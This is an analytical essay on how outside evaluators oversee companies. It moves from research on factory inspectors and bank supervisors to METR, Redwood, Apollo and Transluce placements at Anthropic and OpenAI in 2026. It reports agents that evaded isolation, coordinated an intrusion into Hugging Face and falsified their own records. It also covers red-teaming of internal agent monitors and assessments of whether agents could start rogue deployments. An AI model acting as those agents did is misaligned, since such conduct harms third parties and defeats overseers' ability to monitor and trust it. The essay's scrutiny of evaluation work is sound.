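The device data provide some evidence for that milder remedy. Ball and colleagues separated repeat visits into 1,147 where the investigator had also made the previous inspection and 423 where someone else had inspected in between. Each consecutive return was associated with a recall hazard about 22 per cent higher, and each return after a colleague's visit with a hazard about 40 per cent lower.

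This result fits dulled attention better than leniency, because a friendship with a plant manager would be unlikely to end after one visit by another investigator. Someone who comes back after a gap still knows the plant, and can also compare a colleague's report with what they remember. The estimate rests on only 423 inspections, and the FDA may have had reasons for bringing people back that the data don't capture. Still, it suggests that knowledge of a site is valuable when somebody else checks the site too. According to Outsourcing-Pharma, the researchers concluded that the FDA should rotate investigators. Alternating two investigators at a plant would do this while keeping the knowledge that would be lost if each left for good.

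General experience also helped. Supplier audits recorded more violations when the longest-serving team member had been with the auditing company for longer. Each extra year added less, and on the published coefficients the gain stopped after about nine years. Each additional training course taken by the best-trained member added about 0.14 recorded violations. On these figures, an auditor with eight years' service would record more violations at an unfamiliar factory than either a recruit or an equally experienced colleague who had been there before.

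### Closing a nearby office

Distance is easier to study than tenure, because an agency may close an office for reasons that have little to do with any one bank. The OCC supervises national banks from more than 60 field offices. In *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, three economists explained that local supervisors may treat banks more leniently than headquarters would want, and asked whether this leniency outweighs the benefit of what supervisors learn by being close.

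In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) found that after an office closed, the banks it had supervised paid out more cash, lent more and relied more on borrowed money than similar banks in the same place at the same time, which raised their risk of failure. In their 2017 conference slides, which use data on offices from 1985 to 2015, they estimated the extra increase in leverage (assets relative to the bank's own capital) at about 2 per cent. The increase appeared a year after the closure and lasted for more than four years. The chance of failing rose by up to 0.05 percentage points a quarter, which would come to 0.8 points if it lasted four years.

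The design is strong. Before the closures, leverage at affected banks had followed the same trend as at other banks, and opening an office had the opposite effect of closing one. State-chartered banks in the same places, which the OCC doesn't supervise, did not change. The OCC mostly closed small offices when a larger office nearby was losing business, so it was apparently not reacting to reckless banks.

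When a supervisory office closes, a bank may get new supervisors as well as more distant ones. If distance alone did the damage, the effect should grow with driving time, but in the draft figures it clearly did so for only one size group of banks. Gopalan and colleagues tested whether losing a long relationship was the cause and found that banks with longer ties to the closed office reacted less. Perhaps those banks' supervisors had already become undemanding, so losing them changed little, or perhaps long supervision had left the banks with better habits.

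Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage reached a similar conclusion in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*. Banks whose local regulatory office closed lent more and took more risk, and they had larger loan losses and more failures in the 2008–09 crisis. Nearby supervisors had made banks recognise losses sooner and limited large payouts, and their advice had raised the banks' returns for the risk they took. Supervisors who give useful advice do part of a military adviser's job, and in this case that doesn't seem to have come at the expense of enforcement.

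### What examiners add to the accounts

Being close to a bank helps only if examiners learn things there that headquarters couldn't read in the accounts. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, studied this using the Federal Reserve's confidential ratings from 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. They built a model that predicts each rating from the company's accounts, its previous rating and, if its shares were traded, market data. The model explains 70 to 80 per cent of the variation in ratings. Because the previous rating is confidential and came from an earlier examination, this result doesn't show that the public could have worked out most of what examiners knew.

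Beyhaghi and colleagues then measured how far each actual rating departed from the predicted one, rounded to a whole grade. The average gap was 0.219 grades. Since the gaps come in whole grades, at least 78 per cent of ratings must have matched the prediction exactly. Gaps were 0.027 grades larger when the examination took place on site, or about one extra one-grade departure in every 37 examinations. They were 0.033 grades smaller when the examiner's office was more than 50 miles from the bank. Being on site mattered mainly at privately held companies, which publish less about themselves. When the researchers compared different examiners at the same bank, the distance result held but the on-site result weakened.

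When an examiner's rating departs from the prediction, the difference may reflect knowledge or just temperament. Some of it was temperament, since an examiner who had been one grade harsher than predicted at other banks was about a quarter of a grade harsher at the next one. The average rating also drifted from 0.28 grades too lenient during the financial crisis to 0.08 too strict in 2014, and moving examiners between banks can't correct a bias that all of them share.

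Later outcomes are a harder test of the examiners' judgement, and the results are mixed. After a rating one grade worse than predicted, a company's assets were 5.9 per cent smaller the next year and its capital was higher. But a bad rating can bring restrictions, so a bank might shrink whether or not it deserved the rating. After a rating one grade better than predicted, bad loans rose by 0.1 percentage points of assets, compared with an average of 1.3 per cent. If those examiners had learned something reassuring that wasn't in the accounts, bad loans should have fallen. Either the examiners were wrong or, as Beyhaghi and colleagues suggest, their leniency allowed risk to build up. The study therefore provides good evidence that examiners on site and nearby rely less on the figures, but weaker evidence that they are right to do so.

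### From short visits to years on site

The evidence on repeat inspectors comes almost entirely from short visits. Only 114 of the 4,767 device inspections were the investigator's fourth or later at that plant. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant, by contrast, has spent more than four days there by the end of the first week.

These studies of factory audits probably make newcomers look better than they would in a nuclear control room or a large bank. Factory auditors make short visits and work through a standard list of possible violations, which a trained stranger can do fairly well. A nuclear plant or a bank as large as JPMorgan takes a year or more to learn, so a newcomer there is at a greater disadvantage.

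The studies also count violations that inspectors wrote down, which depends on recognition and reporting, and don't measure whether staff told a familiar inspector more. In the worked example with four steps, a loss as large as the one in Florida would lower a long-serving evaluator's willingness to report from 0.9 to about 0.77, still far above the 0.19 at which the long stay stops being worthwhile. But these studies can't confirm the gain in disclosure that the example assumes.

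Years on site might also do more harm than a few visits, because people who share a building for five years often become friends, which is unlikely to happen by a second audit. The recall hazard was higher after an investigator's third visit than after the second. That increase doesn't show what would happen over a thousand working days, since the effect could level off as easily as it could grow.

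The bank studies come closer, since supervisors deal with the same banks for years, but they measure how far supervisors are from a bank, not how long they have supervised it. Half of the companies in Beyhaghi and colleagues' data had assets below about $580 million, and from 2019 the data exclude the few that moved to a separate rating system for companies with assets of $100 billion or more. Being on site made little difference at companies with publicly traded shares, which include the very large ones where examiners have permanent desks. A supervisor in an office across town, like those the OCC withdrew, is also in a different position from one with a desk inside the bank.

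The result about returning after a colleague's visit is the most likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on short visits. A resident inspector can stay at a site for years and still have someone else examine it from time to time, as visiting specialists do at nuclear plants.

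## Short visits to AI companies in 2026

The research on repeat inspectors mostly concerns brief visits, and the first outside evaluators to work inside AI companies in 2026 also stayed briefly, for between two days and three weeks. Much longer placements began in October. The best-documented visits involved METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. METR wants to find out whether the companies building these agents are on track to lose control of them.

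### How METR gets access

METR has no legal right to enter an AI company. A company can refuse to let it in, decide what it may see, or withdraw from an assessment that has already started.

METR is more independent of AI companies in its funding than in its access. It relies mainly on donations, takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, though it accepts a good deal of free use of the companies' models. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. At the supplier factories that Short and colleagues studied, auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory or its agents paid for the audit. METR has avoided that arrangement, but a company that dislikes its findings can still stop inviting it.

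METR once had much weaker terms. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to describe its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as audits. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

METR also keeps company secrets from most of its own staff. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. This should make companies more willing to share information, but it leaves fewer colleagues able to question a finding and makes it harder to arrange the kind of layered review that bank supervisors use.

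### Four engagements

| Engagement | Time | What the public received |
|---|---|---|
| One METR researcher at Anthropic | Three weeks in early 2026 | An account in March and some further findings in May |
| Frontier Risk Report pilot with four companies | 16 February to 16 March | A full report, in which companies could redact their own information |
| Inquiry at OpenAI into the Hugging Face attack | Six days between 29 July and 16 August | A full report with OpenAI's redactions |
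| One METR and one Redwood Research employee at OpenAI | 21 July to 11 August | A broad summary, with redactions the evaluators could not disclose |

David Rein, a METR researcher, tested part of the software that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents for serious misbehaviour. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that he worked from inside the company and took the place of a misbehaving agent. An Anthropic employee initiated the exercise. According to 4o4 AI's *Red-teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems*, the company gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available throughout to answer questions.

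METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examined whether AI agents used inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's staff did not work inside the companies. Instead, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Each also supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very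 hard to shut down.

The inquiry at OpenAI followed an incident in July 2026, when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, and was working under contract to METR, according to METR's copy of the report.

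OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry would cover and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what they did and why. The agreement excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI gave the investigators agents' transcripts and let them question its researchers, and it could redact anything non-public. For example, the private report quoted more than a hundred passages from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

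While that inquiry was going on, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood were testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA reported that they could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a summary on 22 October. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, they said publicly that the pilot was not meant to provide full transparency about the monitoring system and that they expected more openness in future evaluations.

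Both three-week exercises found flaws in monitoring.

OpenAI's precautions were strict but not unreasonable. AI companies worry that evaluators could take their secrets to rivals, and outsiders could also steal secrets from an evaluator. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

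The terms at OpenAI suggest that deeper access comes with less freedom to publish, so the public may learn least from the visits in which evaluators learn most. In the Hugging Face inquiry, investigators received records that OpenAI had collected for them and could tell readers whether the company had removed anything important. In the monitoring exercise, evaluators saw the company's code but could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Two cases at one company are not much evidence, but the pattern makes sense because someone who has read the code knows more that the company wants to protect.

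The company received the full findings each time, so they reached people with the power to fix any flaws. But a 61-page report that only the company can read does not help governments or the public judge the company, however frank it is.

### What good relations cost

METR described what it gave up to keep companies willing to take part in the Frontier Risk Report pilot. It explained that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way.

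Any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the release of its information. METR names four participants in the report, and readers would not know if a fifth had started and withdrawn. The company with the worst results has the strongest reason to withdraw, so over several rounds silent exits could make the industry look safer than it is.

METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it admitted was subjective. Companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and readers can't see where. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

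METR still stands by its conclusions. It reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to those conclusions, except where it explicitly noted otherwise. It judged the claims it held back to be weak or marginal, and no company could veto the report. It called the pilot an excellent step forward but acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability and that future assessments need clearer standards for disclosure.

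This defence is reasonable for any single claim, because a careful author would leave out an accusation they can't support. But early signs of trouble are often weak individually and form a pattern only together, as they did at Davis-Besse. If an evaluator decides on each redaction and awkward claim separately, every piece of such a pattern could disappear without any one seeming important. METR's staff saw the private material, so they could still notice the pattern, but outside experts could not.

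Avoiding comparisons also has a drawback, because comparisons with peers had drawn attention to both Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank. METR saw confidential information from four AI companies in the same month, so it was unusually well placed to notice if one was more careless than the rest. But publishing a ranking might have led the lowest-ranked company to refuse to take part again, and METR could not compel it.

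A reader commented on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This is probably true of a routine pilot, which a company can leave without anyone noticing, but less clearly true after a public incident, when a company needs outsiders to vouch for its account. OpenAI planned to host the Hugging Face investigators for two days, then invited them back twice.

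Wijk and colleagues, the Hugging Face investigators, had a somewhat different worry. They wrote that they knew they might discourage AI companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They too stood by their conclusions. Their concern was partly about the whole industry, so even an evaluator who never wanted to work with OpenAI again might have felt it. Rotating evaluators would not remove it, since a newcomer would have the same reason to be careful.

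METR was less forthcoming with its donors. Its Progress Report called the Frontier Risk Report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far, and said the access had let METR set a bound on the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". The Progress Report didn't mention silent exits or redactions, although it linked to the full report. Those caveats were probably about evidence rather than editorial freedom, so the two documents don't contradict each other. Still, METR asks companies for candour, and it could have told its supporters about the concessions it made.

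### The May 2026 review

METR has also criticised a company publicly while working closely with it. On 8 May 2026, eleven days before the Frontier Risk Report appeared, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion.

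Much of METR's criticism concerned an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the results were little evidence of the overall risk because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Its own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

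METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had had only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any major field.

METR reviewed a report by Anthropic, then wrote a second review to cover the changes Anthropic planned to make. METR published both reviews and recommended that readers use the first, which assessed the report as METR had originally received it. FDIC managers, by contrast, sometimes removed examiners' findings before the bank saw them.

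The review is good evidence that friendly relations had not made METR unwilling to criticise Anthropic. A METR researcher had spent three weeks inside the company earlier that year, and Anthropic had supplied non-public material for the review. The relationship continued after the criticism, and METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next Risk Report in October and November.

However, METR could be frank more easily here than in the pilot. Other experts could read Anthropic's argument, so METR would have risked embarrassment by overlooking its faults, whereas nobody outside could have noticed if METR had left an unflattering claim out of the pilot. The review also criticised the reasoning behind a conclusion that METR agreed with. Telling the public that a model was dangerous after the company had declared it safe would be a harder test of the relationship, and none of METR's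 work described here required that.

### What short stays could not reach

One examiner needed 18 months to get to know JPMorgan, and these visits lasted three weeks. But someone looking for ways around a monitoring system has to understand that system rather than the whole company. Skilled strangers evidently can do this in three weeks, since they found flaws at both companies.

METR and Redwood had much less chance to see what happened next than a resident inspector at a nuclear plant, who can look at a repaired valve the following week and again the following year. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published. They had tested the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during their visit. By the time the public read the summary, its description of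 the system was three months out of date.

Short stays also give employees little time to learn whether they can trust a visitor. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and found many of them forthcoming, but the questions were about an incident that everyone knew had happened. A worry that nobody has written down is more likely to come up after months of shared lunches. An escort could also make an employee more careful. None of the evaluators reported that anyone held back because of the escort, though they might not have known.

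The investigators lost access to the records when they left the premises. They wrote much of their report elsewhere, and they admit in some of the notes that they could no longer check a detail. In one case they had lost track of which agent wrote a passage they quoted, and had failed to collect similar examples before they left.

The Hugging Face inquiry also shows what extra days can add. The first visit began on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 others, along with 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used. The entries arrived late on the last day, so the investigators warned in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

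The investigators then proposed a broader set of records but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, explaining that collecting everything would take much longer. After the second visit, the investigators calculated that their transcripts held only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the calculation on a larger sample and got about 30 per cent. It then invited them back for a third visit and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, chosen by a simple search that they could check. The final set captured a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board.

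It is partly encouraging that OpenAI responded to the investigators' written account of an unwelcome limitation by giving them more access. It may have done so partly because it was also using their work in its own analysis, or because a report full of warnings about missing data would have looked bad. But the extra access was OpenAI's choice. If it had kept to the original two days, the public would have received a much weaker account, which OpenAI could still have called an outside assessment.

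Even six days on site left gaps that more time could not have filled. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted, so the investigators could not test how it behaved in other circumstances. They also had to ask OpenAI for each set of records because they could not search its systems themselves. A longer visit would not have covered the excluded questions either, such as how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

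Outsiders criticised the length and terms of the visits. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes commentators asking why the team had only six days and why OpenAI had limited the scope. On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested requiring it by law after severe incidents.

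The complaint about credit is only partly fair. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* described the work more narrowly, as a third-party assessment of the models' behaviour, and named the security firm CrowdStrike among the advisers OpenAI had hired to validate key findings. The complaint about terms is stronger, because companies that can set the scope will tend to leave out the questions they least want answered, even if they answer the others honestly.

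### AI agents as readers

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A token is a fragment of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. If each transcript had only one million tokens, the set would total nearly a billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to finish. Three people could not have read everything in six days, or even in six months.

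The investigators therefore had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Teams of AI agents searched the transcripts, labelled the behaviour they found and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators spot-checked this work but acknowledged that in practice they had to defer to it substantially.

The AI agents made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. The investigators learned this during the third visit, then found at least 96 transcripts with falsified entries, all from small experiments. Greenblatt later wrote that the AI analysis was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones, whose parent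 organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

Another problem was that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read and explain the records, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case it described a malicious submission to Hugging Face without making clear that the submission's label was deceptive. They saw no sign that it had lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Nuclear inspectors who depend on a plant's own engineers for explanations face a milder version of this problem. Another company's model might have been more neutral, but OpenAI would then have had to send confidential records to a competitor.

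The inquiry is much more reliable on what the agents did than on why they did it. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had the AI agents help reconstruct them. In a test against about 139,000 known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, although the method was less reliable where known times were sparse. The investigators also asked the AI agents to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their source, and the agents found the exact action behind 93 of them. There is no comparable test for the claim that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, which depends on how a reader interprets the agents' reasoning.

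More time would have helped mainly with the second kind of question. The investigators ran twelve searches across the transcripts but did not have time to read much of the analysis from several of them, including one on how agents had organised themselves into teams. They also misread some of what they examined. Until the third visit, they thought a recurring name in the messages referred to a phase of the agents' project, when it usually referred to the agent coordinating much of the work. Someone who had spent months with such records would probably have understood the name sooner and had a better sense of when the AI's summaries were wrong.

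## Evaluator teams placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigators had only six days at OpenAI. Less than a month after their last visit, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much longer stays. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to improve AI models more slowly. He wanted every leading company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would do so whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Gyges (2026) quotes the passage to attack it in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

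OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the same day that his company would follow Anthropic, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic describes the accord as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That is a much weaker promise than the chief executives made, because an independent external auditor may never work inside the company.

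### Anthropic's terms

In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October METR proposed that AI developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

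Six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic, company laptops, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Most outside evaluators start with less. But this encouragement does not guarantee that managers won't learn which employees shared information.

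Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the models' internal design) remain off limits. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that its architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, where the stakes justify it. The worry is understandable, but an evaluator who knows several companies can also compare them.

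The six also work apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. Day to day, the six will therefore talk mostly to one another and to Anthropic's staff.

METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and the company has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories it set in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the content. METR had no such protection in the Frontier Risk Report pilot.

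METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is creating three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face.

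Amodei and Anthropic have both compared the arrangement to bank supervision, Anthropic on the grounds that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners can demand records by law, and the bank doesn't choose them. METR has neither advantage, but it can publish what it finds, whereas examiners' ratings of banks are confidential. Publishing is METR's main way to put pressure on Anthropic, so the redaction rules matter more to METR than they would to an examiner.

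### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which agreed to different terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "deep access" to internal models and systems, which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with researchers. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord but, as the newsletter thezvi points out, did not mention Altman's pledge.

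METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, looking for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for results. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this examination covers less than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones, METR wrote in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

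Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will study "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or controls. It will ask whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

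Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the limits of its access, which it says is not "employee-like". OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any records beyond those already agreed, but Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which readers of METR's pilot report did not have.

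Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire seems to work mostly for OpenAI, so the table omits it and compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI pilots whose terms are best documented.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
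|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models subvert alignment or controls | Quality and coverage of alignment tests |
| Internal systems | Roughly those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Selected models, tests, transcripts and safety documents |
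| Employees | Anthropic encourages them to share information | Approved contacts; others only after telling OpenAI | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | METR can contest redactions publicly | Employees' statements need attestation or independent proof | No results on internal-only models |

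The last restriction on Transluce may be the most damaging. OpenAI will give it at least one model that exists only inside the company, but Transluce can publish results only on released models, so a problem that appears first in the newest models could stay out of the public report. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. Transluce can therefore report unwelcome findings without relying on the managers responsible for the problem, but this arrangement doesn't send those findings to a regulator or the public.

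### What employees may tell the evaluators

Anthropic's terms make it easier for evaluators to hear worries that nobody has written down, while OpenAI's make it harder in three ways.

OpenAI approves the employees whom Apollo's team may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the employee-level access that Altman had promised. In HeadTopics' copy of the story, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, estimates that only two of the four assessors are allowed to talk to employees. She also objects that none of them can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging tool.

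Under the third restriction, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a week to finish a training run. If Apollo can see the monitor's logs, it can confirm the story and publish it. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI, which may confirm the story or refuse. If OpenAI refuses, readers learn that it declined an attestation but perhaps not what the attestation was about.

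OpenAI has a reasonable case for the rule, since a remark over lunch may be wrong or exaggerated and a careful evaluator would want to check it anyway. But the rule gives the company the decision when the evaluator has no documents, which is when an employee's word matters most. Access to Slack would often provide the missing evidence. Asking for an attestation also shows OpenAI that somebody has talked, and if the list of approved contacts is short, managers may be able to guess who.

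Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions it worked under, which it calls "meta-transparency". METR lacked this right in its early work on GPT-4. It won't restore a disclosure that has been lost, but it stops a report from looking more complete than it is.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A list of approved contacts could also protect employees, since anyone on it knows that the company has authorised the conversation. That protection looks doubtful after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Two of them had helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

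Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that inquiry. In a post reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to third-party safety organisations. He took this to mean the company suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denies.

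OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but gave no details. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations.

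Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI keeps the details private and the researchers say they never received them. The accounts may also be compatible, since OpenAI could sincerely have regarded something Korbak or Balesni told an evaluator as a breach, while the researchers regarded it as part of the job.

The dismissals could affect evaluators in much the same way whoever is right. The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid. The researchers have a stake in the dispute, and nobody has measured whether staff now say less. But an employee who can't tell what Korbak did wrong has good reason to be cautious with the next evaluator. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing the three cases by publishing examples of what an approved contact may safely share.

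Balesni also wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside assessors bargaining for small improvements in their access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised it, and nobody had a good answer. After the November announcement, all three researchers described the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

### METR's findings on the speed of research at Anthropic

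The most revealing report from inside either company since the pledges is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that the assessment began well before the embedded scheme and was separate from it. The assessment ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. None of the publications on METR's list up to 5 November is described as the embedded team's work. That team had been in place for only about three weeks by then, and the pilots at OpenAI are newer.

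METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of the increase came from using AI to do the research. This matters for safety because AI that speeds up its own development could gain dangerous abilities suddenly. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German copy of METR's text on uncutnews.ch, lists the evidence: measures of each stage of training, the computing power used, benchmark scores for internal models, the company's own analyses and forecasts, and interviews with staff.

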